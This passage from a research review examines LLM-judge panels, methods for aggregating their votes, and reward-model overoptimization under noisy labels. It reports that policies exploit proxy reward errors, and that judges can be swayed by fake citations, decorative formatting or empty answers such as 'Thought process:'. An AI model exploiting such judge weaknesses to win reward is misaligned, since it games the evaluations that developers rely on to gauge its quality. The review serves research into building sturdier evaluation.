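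A judge that has the same misconception as the policy will accept the policy's wrong answer. This is a plausible way for similarity to cause the higher scores, but the experiment does not prove that it does.

### Panels that beat single judges

Earlier work on panels was more encouraging. In *Replacing Judges with Juries*, Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) checked answers to factual questions with a panel of three small models, Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5. The panel agreed with human graders more closely than GPT-4 did, at about an eighth of the cost. Kohli points out that a panel can beat the average judge and still lose to the best one. In this study, though, the panel did about as well as its best member. These are the values of Cohen's kappa with the human graders:

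| Question set | Panel | Best member | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.763 | 0.749 (Haiku) | 0.627 |
| TriviaQA | 0.906 | 0.902 (Command R) | 0.841 |
| HotpotQA | 0.867 | 0.873 (Haiku) | 0.830 |

The best judge varied between question sets, and finding it requires true labels. Without them, a panel is a reasonable way to avoid relying on a poor judge. On SNLI, relying on a poor judge would have lowered accuracy by 6.5 points compared with the best one. Weighting the judges differently hardly helped Kohli's panel, even with access to the true labels.

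A stronger counterexample comes from Amazon. In *SynthAVE*, Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026) asked seven models, with three prompts each, whether product descriptions supported statements such as "the color is silver." The average error correlation among the 21 model-prompt combinations was 0.36, which makes them worth about 2.6 independent votes. Yet no single combination outperformed the majority vote. An expert who reviewed 100 unanimous labels overturned none, which suggests an error rate below about 3% for such labels.

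The task may have few items that mislead most judges, in which case a low effective number of judges does little harm. But the comparison also favors the panel. Experts decided the final label only where the panel's majority contradicted the original, machine-generated label. The other 89% of labels stood because the majority agreed with them, so a mistake that the panel shared with the label generator usually counted as a correct answer.

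### Ambiguous items and wrong labels

Human panels do better by Kohli's measure. Ten human labels per item are worth 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes, depending on the dataset, which implies average correlations of 0.08 to 0.16. But the comparison favors people because the correct label is defined as the one most of the 100 raters chose, so a mistake that most people make counts as correct rather than as a shared error. Kohli also drew the ten labels from all the raters' pooled answers, which hides any similarity between particular raters that persists from item to item.

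The most common human label is also a weak standard for ambiguous items, so some answers counted as errors are hardly wrong. Of the 51 MNLI items that all nine judges got wrong, 36 were in the third of items with the most human disagreement. On 22 of the 51, no label had the support of half the raters. On average, 35% of raters had chosen the panel's "wrong" answer.

But ambiguity does not explain most of the overlap, because the judges were still worth only 2.67 votes on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed. Li, Yu and Li also compared the share of judges choosing each label with the share of people choosing it, rather than using a single correct label. By this standard, the 32 judges matched human opinion about as closely as 2.3 to 3.75 randomly drawn human labels would.

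Labels can also be plainly wrong. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) had four language models relabel samples from four datasets on factual consistency. Where the models' combined answer contradicted the original label, two of the researchers judged the item again without seeing either label. Depending on the dataset, 6% to 21% of the original labels were wrong, and these wrong labels accounted for almost half of the models' apparent errors. When the models were more than 95% confident, over two thirds of the labels they contradicted were wrong.

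Mistakes in the answer key could also exaggerate the finding that accurate models make similar errors. Suppose 3% of the answers in a four-option key are wrong, two models always give the true answer to those questions and are marked wrong, and their other errors are unrelated. If each model appears to be wrong on half of all questions, the two will choose the same "wrong" answer 41% of the time when both err. If each appears to be wrong on only 10%, the figure rises to 90%, because most of their shared errors are then errors in the key. φ would also rise. It is unclear how much of the trend in the leaderboard data this explains.

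### Unstated rules in rubric grading

Human raters often follow conventions that nobody has told the judges about. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) examined this with 5,003 grading decisions on essays, dialogues and chatbot answers. They compared three language-model judges, from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, with two "decision models", Jev and Perplexity's Decider, which return a probability for each permitted grade without writing text. On all seven test sets with graded scales, the judges agreed with one another more than with the human labels.

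The researchers then took Jev's 12 most confident errors from each of these seven sets and checked whether the three language models gave the same wrong grade. The models did so in 242 of 252 verdicts, or 96.0%. The expected rate was 50.3%, based on how often each model gives that wrong grade to other responses with the same criterion and human label. The models also repeated 86.5% of the Decider's confident errors, against 47.9% expected. These percentages are not comparable with Kim and colleagues' 60% because the samples contain only confident errors. More expensive models from the same three developers still repeated 94.8% of Jev's errors and 79.8% of the Decider's.

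Missing conventions could explain some of this. On a set of essays by English learners, trained human raters gave one of the top two grades in 36.3% of cases, while Jev and the three language models each did so in at most 4.2%. The raters had the benchmark's own instructions, and the judges had a rubric the researchers wrote. All four may have been too strict because the rubric didn't explain what a top essay looks like. But the Decider read the same rubric and, in one configuration, matched the human labels about as well as individual raters did, so the rubric didn't make every judge strict.

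General strictness also doesn't explain the repeated errors on most of the other sets. The expected rate already includes strictness, yet the language models repeated Jev's errors 19 to 34 percentage points more often than expected on the six sets other than the essays, compared with 9 points on the essays. On sets with several raters per item, the raters disagreed about 62 of the 72 confident errors, so ambiguity may better explain those, but it cannot explain the other ten.

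The causes also affect a reward model differently. Grading every response one level too low does no harm, because a constant shift cancels when the grades become preference pairs. But if the judges never give the top grade, good and excellent responses tie, so a policy gets no extra reward for improving from good to excellent.

Rao and Callison-Burch say their data cannot separate missing conventions from habits the models acquired in training. They suggest giving the judges' rubric to untrained people. If those people made the same errors, the rubric would be the likely cause, and rewriting it would probably help more than adding judges.

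## Aggregation methods that try to remove shared error

Clearer instructions might keep judges from making the same mistake. Three recent methods instead try to combine the judges' existing answers better, with few or no true labels. Weaver weights each judge by its estimated accuracy. CARE looks for hidden causes, such as length, that influence several judges at once. The third method models how pairs of judges vote together. All three beat simple voting in their developers' tests, but two other studies found that elaborate aggregation hardly helped.

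### Weighting verifiers by estimated accuracy

Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2026), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, built Weaver to pick the best of many answers to a question. Llama 3.3 70B writes 100 answers, and 33 verifiers (reward models and judges) score each one. Weaver then takes four steps:

1. It rescales each verifier's scores to run from 0 to 1 and turns them into votes of "correct" or "incorrect". True labels for about 1% of the questions help set the cutoff.
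2. It drops verifiers that accept nearly everything or reject nearly everything, unless the share of correct answers could justify that.
3. It estimates how often each remaining verifier accepts correct and incorrect answers, using how often pairs of verifiers agree.
4. It calculates the probability that each answer is correct and picks the answer with the highest one.

The third step relies on the equation

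P(i and j both accept) = π aᵢaⱼ + (1 − π) bᵢbⱼ,

where π is the share of correct answers, a is the rate at which a verifier accepts correct answers, and b is the rate at which it accepts incorrect ones. The labeled questions supply π. The products are valid only under Dawid and Skene's independence assumption.

On four sets of exam and competition questions, the answer Weaver chose was right 87.7% of the time on average. A single answer from the same model was right 68.4% of the time, and a perfect verifier would have reached 91.9%. Plain averaging of ten top-ranked reward models reached 69.1%, but it used different verifiers from Weaver as well as different weights. With the same verifiers, Weaver beat plain averaging by 2.4 to 10.1 points.

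When verifiers differ widely in accuracy, even rough weights based on a false assumption can provide most of the benefit of weighting. Suppose one verifier is right 90% of the time and four others are right 55% of the time, all independently. Their majority is right only 72% of the time because the four weak verifiers often outvote the good one. With the best weights, the good verifier decides every answer, which raises accuracy to 90%. If a faulty label model instead estimates the accuracies at 80% and 58%, the good verifier still outweighs the other four combined, so accuracy remains 90%.

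Weaver's best and worst verifiers were 29 points apart on average. Few of the verifiers seem to have been near-copies, since the average correlation between two verifiers' scores was just 0.027. If half the answers were correct, two verifiers with independent errors that are each right 80% of the time would have a correlation of 0.36, because both usually match the truth. Many of the 33 verifiers therefore probably carried little information, which is when weighting helps most.

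A large group of copies could still distort Weaver's results, as it can with Snorkel's label model. Dropping one-sided verifiers gives some protection against bad estimates. In one comparison, it raised average accuracy from 79.4% to 85.2%, with nearly all of the gain on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

Saad-Falcon and colleagues also trained a 400-million-parameter model on Weaver's probabilities, much as developers would train a reward model on combined labels. The trained model kept about 98% of Weaver's accuracy. A model that reproduces the labels this closely would presumably reproduce their shared errors too.

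Kohli tried similar weights on the panel of nine judges and found almost no gain:

| Method | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Dawid and Skene's method | 70.7% | 77.6% | 89.5% | 92.7% |
| Weights from true accuracies | 72.2% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |

Kohli concludes that established methods close at most 11% of the gap between the panel and a simulated version of it with independent errors. This figure is based on the best result in the table, 10.5%, which Dawid and Skene's method achieved on AlphaNLI. Weights based on the correlations between judges closed 20.6% of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than majority vote on AlphaNLI. Kohli considers these weights unstable and leaves them out of the 11% figure.

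Weighting votes by accuracy could change few results because the nine judges were similarly accurate, ranging from 64.4% to 71.8% on MNLI. If each vote counts in proportion to accuracy, the four best judges together still have less weight than the five worst. The weights can therefore only break ties, and just 11 of the 1,000 items were tied.

### Separating quality from hidden causes

An aggregator can cancel a bias that judges share to different degrees, if it can work out which part of the scores is bias. Suppose judge A's score is quality plus a bonus for length, and judge B's is quality plus twice that bonus. Their errors are perfectly correlated, so the panel is worth one independent vote, yet 2A − B equals quality exactly. Kohli argues that no weighting scheme can extract a third independent vote from a panel worth about two, and that methods like CARE face the same limit. The example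 shows that this argument doesn't hold in general, and Kohli did not test CARE.

In *CARE*, Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026) try to remove shared error without true labels. They split the inverse covariance matrix of the judges' scores into a sparse part and a low-rank part, as Varma and colleagues did for rules, but here the low-rank part can contain several hidden factors. One of these should be quality and the others biases.

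For numeric scores, CARE treats the strongest hidden factor as quality and weights the judges by how strongly they respond to it. For votes and preferences, it uses the sparse part to divide the judges into three groups without direct links between them. It then averages products of three scores, one from each group, because these averages can determine the hidden factors, whereas many different mixtures of the factors fit averages over pairs equally well. This gives a typical set of scores for each combination of high or low quality with the bias present or absent, which CARE uses to compute the probability that a new response is good.

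The judges were 11 to 20 language models with at most 14 billion parameters. CARE's headline result is a 26.8% reduction in error, from 0.851 to 0.623, but this is relative to a majority vote on UltraFeedback. The best alternative on that dataset had an error of 0.680, so CARE's advantage over it was 8%. Across six datasets with numeric scores, CARE's error was 3% to 25% lower than that of the best alternative. These are the accuracies on the other six datasets:

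| Dataset | Majority vote | Dawid and Skene | Best alternative | CARE, numeric version | CARE, three groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 51.7% | 54.6% | 55.1% | 58.0% | 56.4% |
| Toxic comments | 69.1% | 73.5% | 73.9% | 77.8% | 74.9% |
| PKU, better response | 70.1% | 55.1% | 73.4% | 69.1% | 77.9% |
| PKU, safer response | 69.8% | 54.8% | 73.5% | 69.0% | 73.1% |
| SHP | 62.6% | 61.2% | 64.4% | 54.3% | 69.5% |
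| Summaries | 60.0% | 70.5% | 71.8% | 69.5% | 81.4% |

The three-group version beat every alternative on five of the six tasks, but the numeric version did worse than majority vote on three. Dawid and Skene's method scored 15 points below majority vote on both PKU tasks, as one would expect if many judges shared an error and the method treated their agreement as evidence of accuracy.

Zhao and colleagues also changed responses in ways that should not affect their scores. Adding a fake citation moved the judges' plain average by 0.325 on a ten-point scale and CARE's score by 0.233. Adding emojis and decorative formatting moved the average by 0.506 and CARE's score by 0.375. By this measure, CARE removed about a quarter of the shared bias. It did better against some non-answers. When a response consisted only of "Thought process:", a majority of the judges accepted it as correct 67.4% of the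 time, and CARE never did. When the response was only "Solution", the majority accepted it 55.8% of the time and CARE 37.1%.

On a dataset of peer reviews, one of the factors that CARE set aside as bias had a correlation of 0.49 with review length. This suggests that CARE can detect a length preference, but it doesn't show how much of that preference remains in the factor CARE treats as quality.

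Treating the strongest factor as quality fails if the judges respond more strongly to length. Zhao and colleagues' proof for numeric scores also assumes that the hidden factors affect the judges in orthogonal patterns. Quality presumably raises every judge's score, so if the judges have no direct links, a bias can be orthogonal to quality only by raising some judges' scores and lowering others'. A preference for length that every judge shares doesn't meet this condition. The proof tolerates small departures from orthogonality, but this departure may be large.

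### When the pattern of agreement is informative

Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, model the links between judges directly. The Ising model comes from physics, where it describes how neighboring magnets align. Here each judge j casts a vote vⱼ of 1 for "yes" or 0 for "no", and the probability of a set of votes given the true answer y is proportional to

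exp(Σⱼ hⱼ(y) vⱼ + Σⱼ<ₖ Wⱼₖ(y) vⱼvₖ).

The number hⱼ is judge j's tendency to say yes. A positive Wⱼₖ, much like a correlation factor in Snorkel, means that judges j and k say yes together more often than their individual tendencies explain. Expectation-maximization estimates these numbers without true labels.

If W is the same whether the true answer is yes or no, the pair terms cancel in the comparison between them, so the best rule is still a weighted vote, with weights adjusted for redundant judges. If W differs between the two cases, the best rule also depends on which judges agree.

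Balasubramanian and colleagues illustrate this in a poster with three judges, two of whom tend to agree when the true answer is no and disagree when it is yes. Suppose these two agree 90% of the time when the answer is no and 20% of the time when it is yes, and each says yes half the time in both cases. The third judge is right 60% of the time. If the third judge says no and the other two say yes, the majority vote is yes. But these votes have a probability of 0.6 × 0.45 = 0.27 if the true answer is no and 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.04 if it is yes. If both answers are equally likely beforehand, the probability that the true answer is no is 87%.

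The main theorem shows that a large panel does not make this problem go away. In one example that meets its conditions, 40% of the judges say yes when the true answer is no. When the true answer is yes, their votes are correlated, with 90% saying yes on 80% of items and only 10% saying yes on the other 20%. Each judge is right on 60% of the "no" items and 74% of the "yes" items, so every judge beats chance. A rule that assumes independence treats a 10% yes vote as strong evidence for no. If half the items are "yes" items, it gets 10% of all items wrong, and adding judges doesn't change that. The best rule treats a yes vote near either 10% or 90% as a sign that the answer is yes, and its error rate falls toward zero as the panel grows.

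The theorem is about the best rule for someone who knows these probabilities. Balasubramanian and colleagues say they have not yet extended it to the rules their procedure learns.

The theorem also doesn't apply to most preference data. If the two responses appear in random order and the judges have no position bias, the label A is arbitrary, so a herd that picks the worse response 20% of the time when A is better does so equally often when B is better. A 90% vote for A then looks the same whether the herd is right or wrong, and even the best rule errs 20% of the time. In the Ising model, this symmetry makes W equal for both answers, so only the adjusted weights can help.

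The three real tasks were yes-or-no questions without this symmetry. Ten judges decided whether a passage answers a question, whether a comment is toxic and whether a summary is correct:

| Task | Majority vote | Weights assuming independence | Ising, same W | Ising, different W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 80.4% | 82.0% | 89.9% | 91.2% |
| Toxicity | 69.5% | 69.4% | 78.0% | 79.2% |
| Summaries | 56.1% | 73.7% | 80.6% | 80.1% |

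The Ising rules gained 6 to 10 points over weights that assume independence. The same-W version, which is still a weighted vote, achieved most of this gain. The more flexible version scored about one point higher than the same-W version on two tasks and half a point lower on summaries, which had the fewest items for fitting. The low majority-vote score on summaries may come from judges who lean toward one answer, since about half the summaries were correct and a different cutoff could offset such a lean.

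In the poster, the average W for toxicity is 0.44 to 0.57 among models from the same developer and 0.30 between models from different developers. For relevance, the difference is small, with averages of 0.40 to 0.48 within a developer and 0.38 between developers. As in Kohli's panel, much of the dependence is between models from different developers.

### How far task and scale explain the conflict

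Afrin and Shihab ran CARE against five other rules on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems with answers that a program can check. A very small model, SmolLM2-360M, wrote 32 answers to each problem. Five judges scored them, and each rule picked the answer with the highest combined score. These are the results on 120 test problems:

| Rule | Correct answer selected |
|---|---|
| Best single judge | 7.5% |
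| CARE, numeric version | 9.2% |
| Plain mean | 10.0% |
| Lowest score of the five | 10.8% |
| Mean with a penalty for disagreement | 10.8% |
| Weights from error covariances | 10.8% |

No rule was distinguishable from the plain mean. The mean solved 12 of the 120 problems (10.0%), CARE solved 11, and the best rules solved 13. The 95% interval for CARE's difference from the mean runs from −5.0 to +3.3 percentage points, so the audit rules out a large gain on this task but not a modest one. Only 3% of the generator's answers were right, and for most problems none of the 32 candidates was correct, so no rule could have succeeded on those problems. Using several judges did help, as five judges selected a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than single judges did on average.

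Weaver was tested under much easier conditions. Its generator was right 68% of the time on the first try, so there were usually many correct answers to find. Its 33 verifiers also differed widely in accuracy, whereas Kohli's judges were almost equally accurate. The two studies' results agree in that respect, since weighting by accuracy should help when accuracies differ widely and do little when they are similar. Relying on many verifiers was also less risky for Weaver. On GPQA Diamond, it reached 72.1%, compared with 61.1% for the best single judge, which could only be identified using true labels. On the easier MATH500, the best reward model slightly beat Weaver, at 94.4% against 93.4%.

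The results for the other two methods conflict less than they seem to. Kohli tested neither of them, so the 11% is not a limit on what they can achieve. Afrin and Shihab tested only CARE's numeric version, which had already done badly on some preference datasets, and they used five judges instead of 11 to 20. Kohli's comparison with an independent panel is also a demanding standard, because all nine judges were wrong on 5.1% of the MNLI items and no weighted vote with positive weights can recover those.

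Still, the positive results for CARE and the Ising rule come from the people who developed those methods. Running both on Kohli's votes would be a fairly easy way to measure how much of the gap they close.

### Why scores alone cannot reveal a fully shared error

However good the aggregation method, it faces the limit that Afrin and Shihab proved: scores alone cannot separate quality from an error that all the judges share. The proof is short. Write judge j's score for a response a as

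sⱼ(a) = q(a) + eⱼ(a),

where q is true quality and eⱼ is the judge's error. Now take any function h of the response, such as a bonus for length, and define

q′(a) = q(a) + h(a) and eⱼ′(a) = eⱼ(a) − h(a).

Then q′(a) + eⱼ′(a) = q(a) + eⱼ(a), so every score stays the same. The differences between judges stay the same as well, because h cancels in eⱼ − eₖ. Only the average error changes, by −h(a). (If errors must average to zero over the responses, one can choose an h that does too.)

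Suppose every judge gives the long, wrong answer about boiling eggs an 8 and the short, correct one a 5. The long answer may really be better by 3 points, or the short one may be better by 2 and every judge overrates the long one by 5. Adding judges with the same preference, or more pairs of this kind, wouldn't show which is true, because the scores would be the same either way.

The limit also applies to the two-judge example, where A was quality plus a length bonus and B was quality plus twice that bonus. If long answers really are better, A may be the true quality and only B is biased. The combination 2A − B would then wrongly remove the length bonus, which is part of true quality.

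Each method overcomes this limit by making an assumption. Weaver assumes that verifiers err independently and mostly do better than chance. CARE assumes that quality is the strongest shared influence on the judges' scores. The Ising rule assumes a particular form for the links between judges, and it also needs a convention for deciding which of its two hidden groups of items is "yes".

### What a few true labels add

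A few true labels can resolve ambiguities that remain with unlabeled data. CARE, for example, can use a few human ratings to decide which hidden factor represents quality. Suppose two candidate factors disagree on 25 labeled pairs, and the correct factor is right on 75% of such pairs in general. The factor that matches more of the 25 labels will be the correct one more than 99% of the time.

Learning all the weights from labels takes far more labels than Weaver uses. When Saad-Falcon and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to the verifiers' scores using labels for 1% of the questions, it selected a correct answer on 70.5% of MATH500, compared with 78.0% for taking the model's first answer. Weaver uses a similar number of labels, but only to set the cutoffs and estimate the share of correct answers. It estimates the verifiers' accuracies from unlabeled votes.

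Human labels can also correct a bias that nearly all judges share. *Beyond Consensus* (not the survey of the same name) had 14 language models write feedback on 366 incorrect programs by high-school students, then judge one another's feedback. The models accepted more than 96% of valid feedback in most cases, but typically rejected less than 25% of invalid feedback. A majority vote rejected only 19.2% of invalid feedback. Marking feedback as invalid whenever at least four judges objected raised this to 30.9%, but choosing that threshold required human labels.

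The study's regression method estimates what share g of a model's feedback is valid. If a judge accepts valid feedback at rate t and rejects invalid feedback at rate r, its overall acceptance rate is

g × t + (1 − g) × (1 − r).

Human labels for a few models' feedback make it possible to estimate t and r for every judge, and the equation then gives g for a new model. For example, a judge with t = 96% and r = 25% accepts 75% + 21% × g of all feedback. If it accepts 94%, then g is about 90%. A one-point error in the acceptance rate would change this estimate by almost five points, so fitting all 14 judges together helps. With labels for five models, the largest error in the estimate of g was 1.2 points, compared with 2.8 points for the four-judge veto.

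This method corrects a model's average but does not identify which feedback is invalid, so it can't repair individual training labels. It also assumes that a judge's error rates are the same for every model it assesses. Goel and colleagues found that judges favor models similar to themselves, which already makes this assumption doubtful. Training a policy against the judges would make it even less plausible, because the policy would learn to produce the kinds of invalid feedback that the judges accept.

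### Two quality measures with unrelated errors

Measuring shared error requires comparing the judges with a quality measure, which may have errors of its own. Suppose the judges' errors eⱼ are independent with variance 1, and the quality measure adds independent noise η, also with variance 1. Each judge's measured error is then eⱼ − η. Because η is the same for every judge, any two measured errors have a correlation of 0.5, and a panel of fully independent judges would seem to be worth at most two votes. Afrin and Shihab prove more generally that noise in the quality measure looks exactly like an error that all the judges share, and that it leaves their disagreement unchanged.

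Two measures with noise η₁ and η₂ solve this problem. One compares judge j with one measure and judge k with the other:

Cov(eⱼ − η₁, eₖ − η₂) = Cov(eⱼ, eₖ).

The noise drops out if η₁ and η₂ are unrelated to each other and to the judges' errors. In simulations, the estimate of the panel's shared error stayed within 0.002 of the true value of 0.625, however noisy the measures were.

Two language models are unlikely to meet that condition. Afrin and Shihab compared two reward models from different families that were not on the panel. The models' scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on GSM8K and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, so they can hardly both have measured quality well on the open-ended prompts. Pairing a judge with a program that checks the final answer is more credible, but this is possible only for tasks with checkable answers. Turning the estimate into a guarantee also takes a lot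 of data. On GSM8K, 80 pairs of answers gave a bound too loose to be useful, and Afrin and Shihab estimate that a useful one would take about 100,000 pairs.

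## Random label flips in simulated reward overoptimization

In a simulation, researchers can treat one model's scores as the truth instead of searching for a reliable quality measure. They can then add a known share of wrong labels and measure how those errors affect optimization. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) designed the setup that later studies adapted in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Their labels contained no errors, but true quality still fell once they optimized hard enough.

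### A gold model in place of people

The "gold" reward model has 6 billion parameters and comes from the InstructGPT project. In the simulation, its score counts as true quality. A policy writes pairs of responses, and the gold model labels 100,000 of these pairs by always choosing the response it scores higher. Proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters are trained on 90,000 of the labels. Gao and colleagues then optimize the policy against a proxy and track the proxy and gold scores as the KL divergence grows.

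One of the prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The proxy picked "A sponge" from ten answers, with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. From 100 answers, it picked one about a tornado full of debris, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. From 30,000, it picked a pothole, which had a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge's.

The gold model also makes mistakes, and the simulation treats them as correct. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their setup, which captures the gap between the proxy and the labels but not any gap between the labels and what people want.

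### The two curves and their peaks

Single prompts jump around like this, but averages over many prompts are smooth. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the average gain in gold score over the starting policy is roughly

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d).

A larger α means faster gains at first, and a larger β means they fade sooner. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning cannot hold very close to d = 0, where its slope would be infinite.

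If α = 1 and β = 0.25 for best-of-n, the gain peaks where its slope, α − 2βd, is zero, at d = α/(2β) = 2. That is a KL divergence of 4, or about 147 draws. The peak gain is α²/(4β) = 1, or one standard deviation of the gold scores. The gain falls to 0.66 at 60,000 draws (d = 3.16) and to zero at about 24 million. Halving β would double both the peak gain and the d at which it occurs. For reinforcement learning, the gain peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1), where it equals βd.

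Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n to achieve the same gain, so the same KL does not mean the same amount of optimization. The two methods look more alike in a plot of gold score against proxy score.

Larger proxies had a smaller β. More comparisons also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 hardly beat chance. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons did not change the gold score, while using four times as many new comparisons clearly improved it.

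### Why clean labels do not prevent overoptimization

A proxy learns from a limited number of comparisons and is smaller than the gold model, so its scores contain errors even if every label is right. In the simplest case, the proxy score is the gold score plus an independent error Z. If both follow normal distributions and x is how far a response's proxy score lies above average, its gold score lies above average by an expected

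x × Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(Z)).

If the two variances are equal, half of any gain in the proxy score is real. The gold score rises more slowly than the proxy score but never falls, so this kind of error cannot explain the decline after the peak.

Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to responses unlike any in the training data. For example, if the longer answer is better in every training pair, the proxy learns to reward length, even in answers so long that extra length no longer helps. In other experiments, they saw optimized policies write very long answers where a short one would have been better. They expect unfamiliar responses to account for most of β, though they did not measure this effect separately.

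Random label flips add to Z, the reward model's error. Each flip is random, but the error it leaves in a trained reward model is fixed, so a response that gets an undeserved bonus gets it every time. A policy can exploit this error like any other, but more data reduces it. When Z and the gold score have equal variances, best-of-n achieves 71% of the gain it would achieve with the gold score itself. If Z came entirely from random flips, four times as many comparisons would cut its variance to about a quarter and raise the figure to 89%. The figure would stay at 71% if Z came from a preference for length that all labelers share.

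### Flipping a quarter of the labels

Human annotators typically agree on only 60% to 75% of comparisons. To imitate this, Coste, Anwar and colleagues repeated the simulation with 25% of the labels flipped in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023). Their gold model had 7 billion parameters, and their proxies had 7 million to 1.3 billion. They trained five proxies on the same data, including the flipped labels, and varied only the random seed, which set the order of the data and the starting values of the output layer.

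They tried three ways of combining the five scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a penalty proportional to the variance. These are the best-of-n results for proxies with 44 million parameters and up to 12,500 draws:

| | Clean labels | 25% of labels flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement over single proxies in final gold score | Up to about 30% | Up to about 75% |
| Mean of five | No overoptimization | Overoptimization |
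| Lowest score, or mean with variance penalty | No overoptimization | No overoptimization |

In reinforcement learning, using the lowest score or the variance penalty reduced overoptimization, and adding a small KL penalty of 0.01 prevented it. With a single proxy, preventing it required a KL penalty of 0.2, which also lowered performance considerably. This fits Gao and colleagues' finding that a KL penalty works much like early stopping.

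The two conservative rules work because the proxies disagree. With flipped labels, the five proxies disagreed more from the start. When the policy optimized their mean, the variance of their scores grew about 2.5-fold during training. The policy was therefore moving toward responses that only some of the proxies scored highly. With the variance penalty, the variance grew by only about 20%.

Five networks can fit the same random flips in different ways, so their errors partly differ. If the labels favored longer responses, all five would have the same pattern to learn, leaving little disagreement for the ensemble to penalize. Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles trained on real preference data reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it.

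### How many comparisons noise costs

Gao and colleagues did not find a clean formula for the effect of dataset size. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, from September 2026, provides one. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(K, log M).

M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses. If quality is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the best of 2M responses is on average at most σ√(2 log 2M) above the mean. A KL divergence of K can raise average quality by at most σ√(2K). These two bounds are equal when K = log 2M. Under this formula, ten times as many comparisons justify increasing the KL divergence by only log 10, or about 2.3.

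The experiments used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. With clean labels, the peak gold score closely followed a + b√(log M), with an R² (the share of variation the curve explains) of 0.97 to 0.99. In the noisy version, the researchers drew each label from the Bradley-Terry probability for the pair's gold scores, which flipped 33.6% of the labels. The R² for best-of-n was still 0.951 and 0.963 for the two proxies in this test.

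Noise could have lowered the gold score at every dataset size without lowering R², because R² measures how well the points follow a curve and the researchers refitted a and b for the noisy labels. These figures therefore do not show that the noise was harmless. For the smallest proxy, a + b log M fitted the noisy results equally well, so those results are better evidence of slow growth than of the exact formula. The theory predicts the same growth with noise, but only for larger datasets. The researchers suspect that noisy labels need more comparisons before the trend becomes clear, but they did not estimate how many more.

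In *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, Im and Li (2025) derive how the number of comparisons needed grows with ε, the rate of random label flips. When the data are hard to separate, it grows at least in proportion to 1/(1 − 2ε)², a factor of 4 at a 25% flip rate. When preferred and rejected examples are far apart in the model's internal representation, accuracy can stay high until ε is close to one half.

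In one test, Llama-3.1-8B was trained on statements that express or reject an attitude. The two kinds of statement were 3.6 times as far apart for "willingness to make acausal trades" as for "desire to remove safety precautions", and accuracy held up when more of the labels were flipped.

Im and Li expect the guarantee to extend to flip rates that vary between examples, with the average rate in place of ε. That holds only if the variation is unrelated to the responses. In the length example from the start of the report, the average error rate was 40%, but the reward model ranked long, worse answers above short, better ones.

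### Damage that accuracy does not show

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, flipped between 0% and 50% of the labels in HH-RLHF and trained reward models with 86 million and 2 billion parameters. Flipping 10% lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, and the smaller model's accuracy was still above 61% at a flip rate of 30%. The average score gap between preferred and rejected responses shrank much faster, halving at a flip rate of 16.3% for the smaller model and 32.6% for the larger one.

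Label flips worsened the reward model's ranking of responses as well as shrinking the score gap, and best-of-n depends only on the ranking. Wu generated 64 responses to each of 200 prompts and used the reward model trained on the original labels as the gold standard. The gain from best-of-n shrank as the flip rate rose and disappeared at 50%, where the labels carry no information. Even at 50%, the proxy score kept rising with n. This happens with any scoring rule, because the highest score tends to be higher when there are more responses to choose from, so a rising proxy score is not evidence of improvement.

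The correlation between reward and response length also rose, from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.39 at 50% flips. Randomly flipping half the labels removes any preference for length from them, so the correlation at that point must come from the network itself or from chance patterns in the sample. Even random errors can therefore leave a reward model with a systematic preference. Any length bias in the original HH-RLHF labels counts as true quality in this experiment, which limits the gold standard.

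### A rating shift that never reverses a preference

Annotators often also rate how much better a response is. *Beyond Binary Preferences* used ratings from −3 to +3 and compared two kinds of corruption. One replaced a label with a random level. The other, "systematic shift noise", moved it by one level and is meant to represent annotators who consistently misjudge the strength of a preference. These are the average scores on RewardBench, along with the share of clear preferences that random replacement should reverse:

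| Labels corrupted | Moved by one level | Replaced at random | Preferences reversed by random replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.3% | 84.3% | 0% |
| 25% | 82.8% | 80.4% | 11% |
| 50% | 82.9% | 75.7% | 21% |
| 75% | 80.8% | 72.2% | 32% |
| 100% | 84.6% | 53.2% | 43% |

Three of the scale's seven levels favor the worse response, so replacing 75% of the labels with random ones reverses only 32% of the preferences. The 32% is the figure to compare with flip rates in other studies.

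Despite its name, the systematic shift moves each label up or down with equal probability, so the shifts mostly cancel and don't create a consistent bias. They also never reverse a preference, because the weakest preference, +1, can become a tie or +2 but never −1. The stable scores in the second column show that imprecise ratings of preference strength do little harm to the model.

A constant shift toward the first response would probably also be harmless if the order is random. Nishimori and colleagues prove that, for two-way labels, errors that depend only on position affect the training loss exactly as random flips at the average rate would. A shift of one level toward the longer response would test the effect of shared bias, but the study did not include one.

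### Flips that depend on the responses

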